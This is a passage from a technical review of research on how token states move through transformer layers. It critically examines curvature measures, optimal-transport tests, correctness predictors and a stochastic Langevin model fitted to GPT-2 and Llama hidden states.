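Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, tested this on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Quemy averaged the states over contexts, projected them onto 16 dimensions, and compared the network's moves with the pairing of 4,000 sampled tokens that had the lowest transport cost. After removing the shift common to all tokens, Quemy could judge the cost at only four of twelve layers in the smaller model and five of twenty-four in the larger one, because at the other layers tokens moved too little relative to the spacing between them. The cost was within 10–15% of the minimum at every layer that could be judged,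 except the last layer of the smaller model, where it was 14–27% above the minimum.

Comparing the directions of token moves is a stricter test than comparing their costs. In Pythia-160m, the rank correlation between the actual and optimal moves was 0.41 at the first layer, between 0.38 and 0.62 in most of the middle layers, and 0.89 at the last. Shuffling the pairs gave values near zero. Using single states instead of averages lowered the correlation at the last layer to 0.74. The common shift made up 99% of the cost at that layer, so the agreement concerns the remaining 1%.

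Part of the agreement at the last layer may come from the final normalisation. Dividing a vector by its length is an optimal transport map because it is the gradient of a convex function. In Quemy's other study of Pythia-160m, the last step combined the last block with this normalisation. If the same is true here, repeating the test on the state before normalisation would show how much of the agreement comes from the block.

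Training did not make every layer more efficient. In the smaller model, it raised the correlation at the last layer from 0.64 with random weights to 0.86, but lowered it at the first layer from 0.52 to 0.37.

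## Comparing paths from different kinds of prompt

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, but the vectors its blocks add depend on the text. If hard problems bent token paths more than easy ones, we could learn something about the computation from a path's shape. This is hard to test because prompts that need different computations usually differ in other ways too. A logic puzzle is longer than a single noun, uses other words, ends on a different token and may produce states with larger norms. Any of these differences can change speeds and angles.

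### Turning angles in five families of prompt

Pandey and colleagues compared 150 short prompts, 30 from each of five families, in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They define *curvature* as the mean turning angle in radians, where a right angle is about 1.57.

| Family | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word variations | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
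| Single words from three categories | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Sentences with an ambiguous word | "I walked along the river bank" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "king is to queen as man is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.71 to 0.83 for reasoning and analogy together, but only the reasoning prompts reach that range. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature tracks how demanding a task is and could flag difficult inputs without labelled data.

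The paper's main comparison is between reasoning prompts and word variations, which differ in almost every respect. Sentences with an ambiguous word are a fairer comparison for the reasoning prompts because they are ordinary sentences that need no chain of reasoning. Using them instead shrinks the gap in GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.20 radians, and shrinks it by a similar proportion in the other two models. Analogies exceed these sentences by only 0.03 or 0.04 radians, less than half the standard deviation within either family.

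The remaining gap could come from length, since the reasoning prompts contain two or three statements and the ordinary sentences only one. A control using three unrelated statements of the same length would have tested this. With random weights, the differences between families shrank to less than 0.05 radians, which shows that they depend on training. But a trained model can respond to length and wording as well as to reasoning, so the random-weight control does not rule out length.

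### Angles that are hard to explain

The values correspond to turns of 15 to 48 degrees, so successive steps would point in similar directions. This is surprising because the line-shape scores of other trained models imply that a typical pair of steps is almost perpendicular.

Pandey and colleagues averaged over all tokens in a prompt, so the push that the tokens share makes up more of each step. This can lower the angle if the push keeps its direction from layer to layer. But word variations such as "cat" and "a cat" have the smallest angles, even though they are the shortest prompts and averaging affects them least.

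The first token could matter more. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes states with unusually large norms at the first position in GPT-2 and LLaMa models. If several successive blocks build up the same huge entries, their steps are nearly parallel, and this token dominates the average more in shorter prompts. After that, steps have ordinary sizes, so this would explain small angles at only a few layers. Prompt length doesn't explain how the prompt families rank by angle either, because single words have larger angles than the slightly longer word variations.

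The study's own numbers suggest a deeper problem. Pandey and colleagues also report the cosine between successive averaged states, which they use to divide the model into three phases. In GPT-2, the cosine is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 at the end. Even at the highest value in each range, the state turns by 57, 32 and 46 degrees per layer, or about 510 degrees over 12 steps.

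A path can't turn the state that much without bending a lot itself. A straight path turns the state by at most 180 degrees, even if it passes close to the origin, and each further degree needs at least one degree of turning between steps. GPT-2 makes eleven turns of 18 degrees on word variations, which allows at most about 375 degrees. If the cosines hold for these prompts, the two results contradict each other. Averaged over all five families, the limit is about 530 degrees, but a path can approach it only if it starts by heading almost straight for the origin, ends heading almost straight away from it, and always bends the same way. Rescaling the states wouldn't remove the conflict, because the limit depends only on their directions.

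Until someone recomputes these angles for each token, without the first one, they are weak evidence about reasoning.

### Related prompts and ambiguous words

To measure whether related prompts draw together, Pandey and colleagues define a *convergence index* at each layer:

CI = (mean distance from a category's prompts to prompts outside it) − (mean distance within the category).

Each state is first divided by its length, so the largest possible distance between two states is 2. Suppose the states of two animals have a cosine of 0.90 and those of an animal and a vehicle have a cosine of 0.63. The distances are then 0.45 and 0.86, and the index is their difference, 0.41.

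The index was near zero in early layers and rose from about the middle of each model. Averaged over animals, vehicles and emotions, it peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5, between 75% and 86% of the way through the layers. Shuffling the category labels reduced the peak to 0.02 or 0.03, so the high values depend on grouping by meaning.

"Convergence" is a stronger word than the index supports. The index also rises if the animals stay at the same distance from one another while the vehicles move away. Reporting the two distances separately would show which happened. (Whether nearby states are drawn towards an attractor is another question again, which needs a different test.)

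Pandey and colleagues tested ambiguous words with 15 pairs of sentences, such as one about a river bank and one about a savings bank. In GPT-2, the distance between the two representations grew from 0.11 at the embedding to 0.67 at the last layer. They report a 5.6-fold increase, although the two figures give 6.1. The distance grew 4.9-fold in TinyLlama and 5.1-fold in Qwen2.5, and the separation began at 20 to 25% of the depth in all three models. For matched pairs with unambiguous words, the distance grew only 1.1-fold.

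That control result is surprising. Attention brings context into the state of every word, so the states of an unambiguous word in two different sentences should also move apart, though perhaps less. The starting distance is puzzling too. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 add no position information to their embeddings, so the same word starts from the same state in both sentences. That would make the starting distance zero and the ratio undefined. If the researchers averaged over whole sentences instead, the starting distance would mostly reflect the other words.

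The caption of the figure that plots this separation gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", so some of the published values may be placeholders. This is a reason not to rely on the 20 to 25% result until someone repeats the experiment.

### Emotionally and morally loaded wording

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, used prompts that were much closer in length and wording. Each of 20 sentence frames has a neutral version and four loaded versions, one for each combination of positive or negative and moderate or strong. In "practice your delivery repeatedly", for example, "repeatedly" is replaced by "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately". Manson ran all 100 sentences through Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b.

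Manson's curvature is not a turning angle. It uses the velocity v and the vector acceleration a, estimated from three successive states:

κ = √(|a|²|v|² − (a·v)²) / |v|³.

Manson measures a vector's length by how much the vector would change the scores of the tokens in the vocabulary. The curvature, κ, is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the path at each point. Like kinematic curvature, κ shrinks as steps get longer, even if the turns stay the same. For two steps of equal length s that meet at a right angle, κ is 2.83/s.

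This dependence on scale affects two of Manson's conclusions. Average curvature was 0.074 in Llama and 0.000037 in Gemma, a 2,000-fold difference that Manson reads as weak bending in Gemma. But changes in step length between prompts were about 500 times larger in Gemma, so most of the difference in curvature probably comes from scale. Manson also found that curvature was high where total movement was low, with a correlation of −0.89 in Llama, and suggests a trade-off in the model between distance and reorientation. But dividing by length produces such a correlation by itself. Curvature had almost no correlation (−0.01) with a measure based on the angles between steps.

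Loaded wording had little effect on the averages. In Llama, mean curvature was between 0.2% and 0.9% higher than for the neutral sentences. In Gemma, it was up to 1.6% lower for some variants and up to 1.3% higher for others.

A loaded word raises the curvature at some positions and lowers it at others, so differences from the neutral sentence are around 10% at individual positions but less than 1% on average. Manson's main test therefore uses absolute differences. In Llama, these grew from 0.0063 for moderate positive words to 0.0085 for strong ones (p = 0.006), but negative words showed no reliable increase (p = 0.27). No comparison in Gemma showed a reliable increase.

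Swapping in any other word would also produce absolute differences. Manson lists as limitations that the study doesn't test synonym swaps, scrambled sentences or random weights, or link its results to the model's behaviour. Stronger words may also be rarer, and Manson doesn't report matching the words for frequency.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning

If the shape of a path reflects how well a model reasons, it should help predict whether the model's answer is right. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested this on solutions that seven models wrote, and also tested simpler predictors. They averaged raw speed over all layers and all generated tokens, and called this average the layer-wise change.

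They score each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A predictor no better than chance scores 0.5. They reversed the sign of token count because wrong solutions tend to be longer. The results for the GSM8K maths problems were as follows.

| Model | Layer-wise change | Token count | Highest token probability | StALT |
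|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The first five are reasoning models, trained to write long solutions before they answer. Correct solutions had slightly longer steps on average in these models, but shorter steps in the other two. Counting tokens worked better than measuring layer-wise change in all seven models, and the same was true on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

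Furuya and Tanimura's StALT measures how far the state moves from one generated token to the next at a fixed layer, and gives most weight to the layers where the token's own step through the layers is longest. In practice, these weights seem to select a single layer. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the score stayed at 0.777 whether the measure used only the layer with the longest step or a much softer weighting. StALT therefore mostly measures movement along the text, and the path through the layers only determines which layers it emphasizes.

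StALT beat token count by one to five points for the three Qwen3 models on graduate-level science questions and on the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. For SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, it did worse than token count on both. In one check on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, StALT still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, so it captures something besides length. Testing whether it adds to length and confidence together would require fitting a predictor with all three.

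In the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, how far the state turns between layers is as informative as how far it moves. The cosine similarity between successive layers scored 0.34, 0.30 and 0.33. Similarity falls when distance rises, so the two can be compared by reversing the sign of the similarity, which gives 0.66, 0.70 and 0.67, almost exactly the scores for step length. The result for these models therefore doesn't depend on state length. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal lies in the size of the movement and not in its direction, because replacing distance with cosine similarity lowered the scores, often below 0.5. But scores below 0.5 are expected if direction carries the same signal.

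*Tracing the Traces* (2025) seems to disagree with Furuya and Tanimura. It reports that incorrect reasoning accumulates larger shifts, while correct reasoning moves more directly towards its final state. The difference may come from solution length, because Furuya and Tanimura averaged over tokens. A long wrong solution can accumulate more movement in total even if each token moves the state less.

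The classifier that Damirchi and colleagues trained on full steps uses more information about a path than its average speed. After training on one science benchmark, it chose the correct answer on other benchmarks 79% of the time. It scored 74% when it read only the final token's path, and a similar classifier that ignored the order of the steps scored 73%. This suggests that the order holds some information, although the two classifiers also differ in design.

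These accuracies may not be stable. On ARC-Challenge, the benchmark used for training, Damirchi and colleagues report 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reused the method with the same model and found 62%. In that paper, a simple classifier on one middle-layer state reached 69%. The two studies may have scored answers differently.

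The follow-up also tested simple baselines. Picking the shortest answer was right 89% and 96% of the time on two question sets, so the researchers dropped those sets. On four sets of factual questions, the classifier that reads only steps chose the right answer 39 to 58% of the time, compared with 58 to 75% for the model's own probabilities. On reasoning questions, the classifier averaged 63% and the probabilities 55%.

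### Sentence endings

In ordinary text, He and colleagues found that layer curvature and the length-to-chord ratio both fell at sentence endings. Using ordinary text avoids some of the problems of hand-written prompts. The next sentence can't have caused these falls, because a token's path through the layers doesn't depend on later words.

He and colleagues tested whether other properties of the word could explain the drop. Their regression included the number of grammatical relations still open, the effort needed to complete one, how unusual the word was given the previous four words, its position in the story, and the story itself. Adding a marker for sentence endings still improved the fit substantially for both measures of the layer path, but only slightly for surprisal, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability. Prediction difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the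 whole explanation.

The regression leaves out word frequency, state length and the number of tokens in a word. The last omission is serious because He and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens in a word, including attached punctuation. The state of a word at the end of a sentence is therefore usually an average over at least two tokens, the word and its full stop.

Averaging over tokens can by itself straighten a path. Suppose a tenth of each step's energy lies along a direction that persists from layer to layer, and the rest is unrelated between layers and between tokens. Successive steps of one token then have a cosine of 0.10, or an angle of about 84 degrees. Averaging two tokens halves the energy of the unrelated part, which raises the cosine to 0.18 and reduces the angle to about 80 degrees. This could be tested by leaving out the punctuation tokens or by comparing sentence endings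 with words before a comma.

He and colleagues suggest that paths become more direct as a sentence's grammatical relations resolve. That could still be right, but the effect of the full stop is a simpler explanation to rule out first.

### What a causal test would look like

In all these studies, the researchers changed the text or compared existing texts, then looked at the path. Furuya and Tanimura also changed how the model reasons, by switching its thinking mode on and off or giving it part of the solution. None of this shows whether the path's shape affects the answer. Testing that requires changing the shape and the content separately, each while the other is held fixed.

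To test whether bending helps a model reason, one could straighten the path of a reasoning prompt at a middle block. This means replacing the block's step with one of the same length that points closer to the previous step, then running the remaining blocks as usual. A comparison run would receive a shift of the same size that leaves the turning angle unchanged. If bending helps, straightening the path should reduce accuracy more than the comparison shift does. In both runs, a simple classifier should still be able to read the facts in the prompt from the state, or the shift has changed the content as well. King and colleagues made a similar comparison for paths along the text, where shifts within the plane of the path affected the model's uncertainty and random ones didn't.

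If neither the later blocks nor the unembedding reads a direction, a large step along it bends the path sharply but affects the output only through the normalisation, which divides by the state's length. The total turning angle therefore can't be what the model uses. At most, the path's shape could matter within the directions that later blocks read.

The reverse test can hold a path's shape exactly fixed, because adding the same vector to every state leaves all the steps, speeds and turning angles unchanged. If the vector is the difference between the states for "Paris" and "Rome", the path keeps its shape but carries a different fact. A researcher would have to force the original steps at each later block, because the blocks would otherwise respond to the change. If the prediction then switches with the fact, the answer depends on the path's position and not only on its shape.

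Better-matched prompts would also help, even without any intervention. With the prompt "A is greater than B. B is greater than C.", comparing A with C takes two steps. The prompt "A is greater than C. B is greater than C." has the same words and length, but already contains the answer. If both prompts end with the same question, prompt length, word frequency and the final token can't explain a difference between their paths.

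## Fitting a stochastic model to many paths at once

Speeds, angles and comparisons between prompts describe token paths one at a time or through averages. In *Lines of Thought*, Sarfati and colleagues tried to describe thousands of paths with one equation. The equation predicts a token's later state from an earlier one with a linear rule, and treats the rule's error as random noise.

### Why use chance to describe a deterministic network?

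Running the same text through a model twice gives the same path, so the noise in a stochastic model of these paths comes from leaving out information the network uses. For example, the last token's state at layer 12 doesn't determine its state at layer 13, because attention also brings in information from the other tokens. Predicting the next state from the last token's state alone therefore leaves an error, which the stochastic model describes statistically.

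Climate scientists treat weather in the same way when they model the slow ocean. Gottwald, Crommelin and Franzke (2016), in *Stochastic Climate Theory*, explain the idea with two linear equations, where x is the variable of interest and y is the one to leave out:

dx/dt = a x + b y
dy/dt = c x + d y.

Solving the second equation for y and inserting the result into the first gives

dx/dt = a x + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^{d(t−s)} x(s) ds + b e^{dt} y(0).

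The first term depends only on the present value of x. The integral is a memory term, because y responded to earlier values of x and now affects x in turn. The last term depends on the unknown starting value y(0), so it acts as noise. The equation is exact until a modeller drops the memory term and replaces the last term with a fresh random kick at every moment.

Gottwald and colleagues say that omitted variables can be treated as random noise when they change much faster than x, or when x depends weakly on a very large number of them. In both cases, many nearly independent effects on x add up, and their sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Real systems never fully meet these conditions, and the approximation is worst over short times, before the effects have become independent.

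For a transformer, let x be the last token's state and y the states of the tokens before it. In GPT-2, attention only runs from earlier tokens to later ones, so x never affects y. That makes c zero, and the memory term disappears. The noise is still correlated across layers, however, because the same earlier tokens feed every layer. Suppose the context pushes the last token by the same amount at every layer, with variance 1 across prompts. After ten layers the deviations have variance 100, whereas ten independent pushes would give 10. With only 24 layers, the pushes also have little time to become independent.

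Sarfati and colleagues apply this kind of equation across a model's layers. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* applies it to written reasoning, with hidden regimes that change both the predictable part and the noise.

### From *Walden* to a cloud at each layer

Sarfati and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks and states with 1,024 entries. They typically used 3,000 to 14,000 chunks of *Walden*, each 50 tokens long. Each chunk gives one path of 24 points, which are the last token's states after each block.

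For each layer t, they placed the N states side by side as the columns of a matrix M(t) and computed its singular value decomposition,

M(t) = U(t) Σ(t) V(t)ᵀ.

The columns of U(t) are perpendicular directions in the state space, starting with the one along which the cloud is largest. The singular values σ₁(t), σ₂(t), …, on the diagonal of Σ(t), measure the cloud's size along each direction. Column i of V(t) lists the tokens' positions along direction i, rescaled to form a vector of length one.

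To test how many of these directions matter, they kept only the state's K leading directions after each layer and let the model continue from there. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the divergence was about 10% of the divergence between the outputs for two unrelated inputs, so a quarter of the directions recovers most of the output distribution. This comparison is lenient because unrelated texts usually have different likely next words, and a tenth of that divergence could still change the most likely word in some contexts.

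The 256 directions also change with depth. The leading ones turn only slightly from one layer to the next, but over the whole model they turn so far that expressing them takes all 1,024 coordinates, so Sarfati and colleagues describe the paths as lying on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. The true dimension could be lower, because the method counts straight axes. A circle, for example, has one dimension but needs two axes.

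### The rotate-and-stretch map

The linear rule assumes that the cloud turns and stretches like a solid object and carries each token along:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ).

Here x(t) is the token's state after layer t, and τ is the number of layers to predict ahead. R(t) is the matrix of singular directions U(t). Λ(t,τ) is a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ(t+τ)/σᵢ(t), and w(t,τ) is the *residual*, the part the rule does not predict.

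The formula is applied from right to left. Suppose the cloud's directions at layer t are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with singular values 2 and 1. At the later layer they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. A token at (2, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 along the old directions. The first singular value doubles, so the first coordinate becomes 4, and the second stays at 1. Using these coordinates along the new directions gives 4×(0, 1) + 1×(−1, 0) = (−1, 4).

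The noise in the stochastic equation has two parameters, but the map has about 12.6 million. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free parameters, and the total covers the rotations and singular values for 24 layers. This is about 28 times fewer than the 355 million weights of GPT-2 medium. Sarfati and colleagues describe the equation as having few parameters, which is true only of the noise.

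### What the residuals look like

Sarfati and colleagues found that each coordinate of the residual was approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

variance of wᵢ(t,τ) = α e^{λ(t+τ)}.

The constant α sets the scale and λ sets the growth rate. Every coordinate has the same variance, and different coordinates are uncorrelated. The variance depends on the layer being forecast, t+τ, but not on the starting layer.

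In GPT-2, λ is about 0.18, so the variance grows by about 20% (a factor of e^0.18) for each later arrival layer. The typical size of the residual, the square root of the variance, grows by about 9%. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, λ is about 0.27, so the variance grows by 31% per layer and the typical size by 14%.

The reported value of α for Llama 2 is −5.4. A variance can't be negative, so this must be the intercept of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the variance. If the logarithm is natural, the line rises from about −4.9 at layer 2 to 3.2 at layer 32. In base 10 this is −2.1 to 1.4, which agrees with the scale of roughly −2 to 1 on which Sarfati and colleagues plot the Llama 2 variances. Because α may not mean the same thing for each model, only the growth ratios are safe to compare.

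The residual contains much of what distinguishes one text from another. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a token's meaning may lie in this individual variation rather than in the average path. They imagine hybrid models in which a small set of equations computes the average path and a smaller neural network computes the residual.

### The continuous equation

To describe the path between layers as well, Sarfati and colleagues let τ shrink towards zero and obtain a *Langevin equation*. Physicists use such equations for a particle that moves under a predictable force and random kicks:

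dx = [ Ṙ Rᵀ + R Ṡ Rᵀ ] x dt + √(α λ e^{λt}) dW.

A dot means the rate of change with depth. The term Ṙ Rᵀ rotates the state along with the cloud's directions. S is the diagonal matrix of the logarithms of the singular values, so Ṡ holds their relative growth rates, and R Ṡ Rᵀ stretches the state along the current directions. These two terms together form the drift. If each layer stretches every direction by 5% and rotates one plane by 10 degrees, the drift moves a state in that plane along the spiral used earlier to compare speeds.

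The last term is the noise, where W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a depth interval of length Δt, each coordinate of W changes by an independent, normally distributed amount with variance Δt. Since R and S are defined only at whole layers, Sarfati and colleagues interpolated the singular values with polynomials and the rotations with matrix logarithms.

The *Fokker-Planck equation* gives the same model in terms of the whole cloud. Let A(t) be the drift matrix in square brackets and p(x,t) the density of tokens at position x and depth t. Then

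∂p/∂t = −∇·( A(t) x p ) + ½ α λ e^{λt} ∇²p.

The first term on the right carries the density along with the drift, and the second spreads it out in all directions. Because the drift is linear, a normally distributed cloud stays normal at every depth. The equation can rotate, stretch and blur such a cloud, but can't split it into separate groups of tokens.

### The predicted cloud matches by construction

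Sarfati and colleagues compared the true positions at a later layer with those the map predicts, and the two clouds of points overlap. They also trained a linear classifier, which looks for a flat boundary between two sets of points, to tell true from predicted positions. Its accuracy on test points was between 46% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A short calculation shows why this is weak evidence for the map. Apply it to every token at layer t at once, and write a prime for the later layer:

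U′ Σ′ Σ⁻¹ Uᵀ M = U′ Σ′ Σ⁻¹ Uᵀ U Σ Vᵀ = U′ Σ′ Vᵀ.

The true later cloud is U′ Σ′ V′ᵀ, which differs from the predicted cloud only in having V′ in place of V, the matrix that records each token's position. The columns of each of these two matrices are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying either cloud by its own transpose gives U′ Σ′² U′ᵀ. The predicted cloud therefore has the same second moments as the true one (the same average squares and products of coordinates), whatever the blocks did to individual tokens.

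The classifier couldn't easily find a difference in the means either. The states aren't centred, so the first singular direction points roughly towards their mean, and the tokens have similar positions along it. The map reproduces this direction and its singular value, which determines most of the mean.

The map can reproduce the cloud exactly and still put every token in the wrong place, as an example with four tokens shows. Suppose the tokens start at (±1.01, 0) and (0, ±1), and the next block moves the first pair to (±1, 0) and the second pair to (0, ±1.01). Each token moves by only 0.01, but the direction of greatest spread changes from horizontal to vertical. The map sends the old direction of greatest spread to the new one, so it predicts that the token at (1.01, 0) will move to (0, 1.01) or (0, −1.01). The predicted cloud matches the true one, but every token's predicted position is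 about 1.42 units from its true position.

Such swaps seem likely in GPT-2 outside the leading directions. If 1,024 singular values spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, neighbouring values differ by only 0.7%, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3% for a single value with 3,000 chunks. The leading directions are less likely to swap, since Sarfati and colleagues found that the first four turn only slightly between layers. But the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, and a flipped sign would move a token to the opposite side of the cloud unless the researcher corrects for it.

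The same algebra limits what the noise can look like. The residual along the later direction i, listed over all tokens, is σᵢ′(vᵢ′ − vᵢ), where vᵢ and vᵢ′ are the matching columns of V and V′. Its sum of squares is

2 σᵢ′² (1 − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the cosine between the two columns. This can't exceed 4σᵢ′². Sarfati and colleagues report that the singular values fall over several orders of magnitude, so the residual must be tiny along the last directions. It can't have equal variance in every direction, as the formula for the noise assumes. Quemy also found correlated noise in a similar model fitted to Pythia.

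The checks that Sarfati and colleagues ran would not have detected this. They compared the 1,024 coordinates of the state, each of which mixes many singular directions. Even if all the noise lay in 100 random directions, the coordinates would have variances within about 14% of one another. Their correlations would be around 0.1, which is hard to see in a plot that runs from −1 to 1. Mixing many directions also makes each coordinate look normally distributed, by the central limit theorem.

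The noise also makes the simulated cloud too wide. The map alone already reproduces the later cloud's second moments, and adding independent noise can only increase them. The real residual doesn't widen the cloud because it points partly against the prediction, so tokens that the map places far out tend to end up closer in. The continuous equation also makes the cloud too wide, because its drift alone already changes the second moments exactly as they change in the real cloud.

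### A ten-layer forecast that errs no more than a one-layer forecast

According to the variance formula, a forecast from layer 10 to layer 20 has the same error variance as one from layer 19 to layer 20. Sarfati and colleagues treat this as a regularity, but accumulating noise doesn't behave this way. If each layer adds independent noise whose variance grows by 20% per layer, the ten-layer forecast should have about five times the error variance of the one-layer forecast.

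The error depends on 2σᵢ′²(1 − cᵢ), and σᵢ′ is the same in both forecasts for a given arrival layer, so a constant error requires the cosines cᵢ to be about equal on average. A token's position within the cloud at layer 20 would then have to be about as similar to its position at layer 10 as to its position at layer 19.

This could happen if each token kept a fixed offset within the cloud while every layer replaced the previous layer's scatter with its own. Quemy found that the fitted noise in Pythia does contain a component that persists for each token. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because each block adds to the old state in the residual stream instead of replacing it, so neighbouring states should be more alike than distant ones.

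The swaps are another possible explanation. If the map sends many directions to the wrong partners, it loses most of a token's individual position in a single layer. The cosine is then already close to zero, and adding nine more layers can hardly make the forecast worse. When the cosine is zero, the error variance along a direction is twice the cloud's mean square there, so predicting zero would halve the error. The map does better than a prediction of zero only where cᵢ exceeds 0.5.

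For a constant cosine, the residual variance is proportional to the squared size of the cloud, so λ may reflect a widening cloud rather than more random behavior in later layers. A growth rate of 20% per layer may mean only that the cloud widens by about 9% per layer. Dividing the residual variance by the cloud's variance at the arrival layer, in each direction, would separate the two effects.

### The variance that the continuous equation loses

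The step from the layer-by-layer formula to the Langevin equation changes the amount of noise. A forecast over zero layers should have no error, because x(t+0) is x(t). The variance formula gives α e^{λt} instead. For small τ it becomes

α e^{λ(t+τ)} ≈ α e^{λt} + α λ e^{λt} τ.

The derivation keeps only the second part, which grows with τ, and uses it as the noise term in the continuous equation. It drops the first part, which is much larger over a single layer.

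We can compute how much variance remains by adding up the continuous noise between t and t+τ:

∫ α λ e^{λs} ds = α e^{λ(t+τ)} (1 − e^{−λτ}).

Over one layer of GPT-2, 1 − e^{−0.18} is 0.16, so the continuous equation adds only about a sixth of the variance given by the discrete formula. For Llama 2, it adds about 24%.

This sum leaves out the drift, which also amplifies noise that entered at earlier layers. If the drift increases the variance by the same 20% per layer, the share becomes λτ.

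| Layers ahead | Discrete formula | Continuous noise, without stretching | Continuous noise, with stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.80 |

Without stretching, the continuous noise approaches the discrete formula only over long distances. With stretching, it matches the formula at a distance of between five and six layers and exceeds it beyond that. No choice of constants would remove the mismatch, because the variance of a diffusion must shrink to zero as the distance does, while the fitted variance stays the same however short the forecast. The two equations are different models, so simulating one successfully over many layers doesn't confirm that the other describes a single layer correctly.

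### Random words and random weights

Sarfati and colleagues ran controls to test whether the regularities depend on language and on training. They trained a linear classifier on 70% of 14,000 paths, using 10-token chunks, to find the flat boundary between *Walden* and random tokens. The two bundles of paths still share much of their route, so a map fitted to *Walden* would learn that route, but we would learn little from this about how the network processes a sentence.

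The weights matter more. In GPT-2 with random weights, the residual variance no longer followed the exponential formula. The residuals were also far from normal, with an average excess kurtosis between 1 and 1.5. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is zero for a normal distribution.

Part of this contrast repeats an earlier finding. Residual variance depends on the size of the cloud, so it can grow exponentially only if the cloud does, and Aubry and colleagues had found that states grow roughly exponentially in trained models but not in untrained ones. The change in kurtosis is more informative because rescaling the cloud wouldn't affect it. It suggests that training changes how individual deviations arise, perhaps because a trained network combines information from many context tokens.

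When only the later layers have random weights, paths stall at layer 12, perhaps simply because the state is already long at that depth and the untrained blocks take steps too short to move it. Rescaling the random blocks' outputs to the lengths of the trained blocks' outputs would test this.

*Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, a conference abstract, applies the method to other language models and reports that they pass through distinct learning stages.

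### The last layer breaks the pattern

The equations describe Llama 2 7B up to its last layer, but they fail at the last layer of the more recent models. In Mistral 7B, the variance formula holds up to layer 31, and the residual variance at layer 32 is much larger than predicted. In Llama 3.2 1B, both the mean and the variance of the residuals deviate from the equations at layer 16, its last. The 3B version has the same anomaly. All the models deviate somewhat in their first few layers. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning causes these deviations, since it might affect the first and last layers most.

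The algebra of the map suggests a simpler explanation. The residual variance at the last layer is proportional to the squared size of the last cloud, so anything that suddenly widens this cloud will produce an anomaly, even if individual tokens are no less predictable. Many open models show a real jump at the last block, which could have this effect.

The final normalisation could also make the residual variance break from its trend at the last layer. Sarfati and colleagues meant to exclude this normalisation, but they took the states from the software library's list, and Tsatsos found that the list's last entry is already normalised for Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B the normalisation seems to make the last token's state about 1.9 times as long. If the whole cloud of states widened in proportion, the residual variance would rise 3.6-fold, compared with 1.31-fold for an ordinary layer of Llama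 2. The size after normalisation depends on each model's learned gains. In Llama 2 it could happen to fall near the trend, which would explain why that model shows no break.

This mistake is easy to make. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis normalised the last state twice for this reason. The most likely word computed from that state matched the model's own choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100% of cases, and one of the paper's conclusions changed.

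To find the cause of the anomaly in Mistral and Llama 3.2, one could use a hook to capture the last block's output before normalisation and repeat the fit. If the anomaly disappears, it came from the normalisation. If it remains, comparing the residuals with the size of the token cloud would show whether the last block scrambles the tokens' relative positions or only spreads them further apart.

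## Testing the fitted model on paths it has not seen

The map that Sarfati and colleagues fitted matches the later cloud by construction, so we learn little about individual tokens from a good match. A harder test is to fit a rule on some tokens and predict the steps of others. Quemy did this for the averaged paths of 25,268 next tokens in Pythia-160M and repeated it in Pythia-410M. Whether the rule looks linear depends on how many coordinates of the state it uses.

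### The linear map as a baseline

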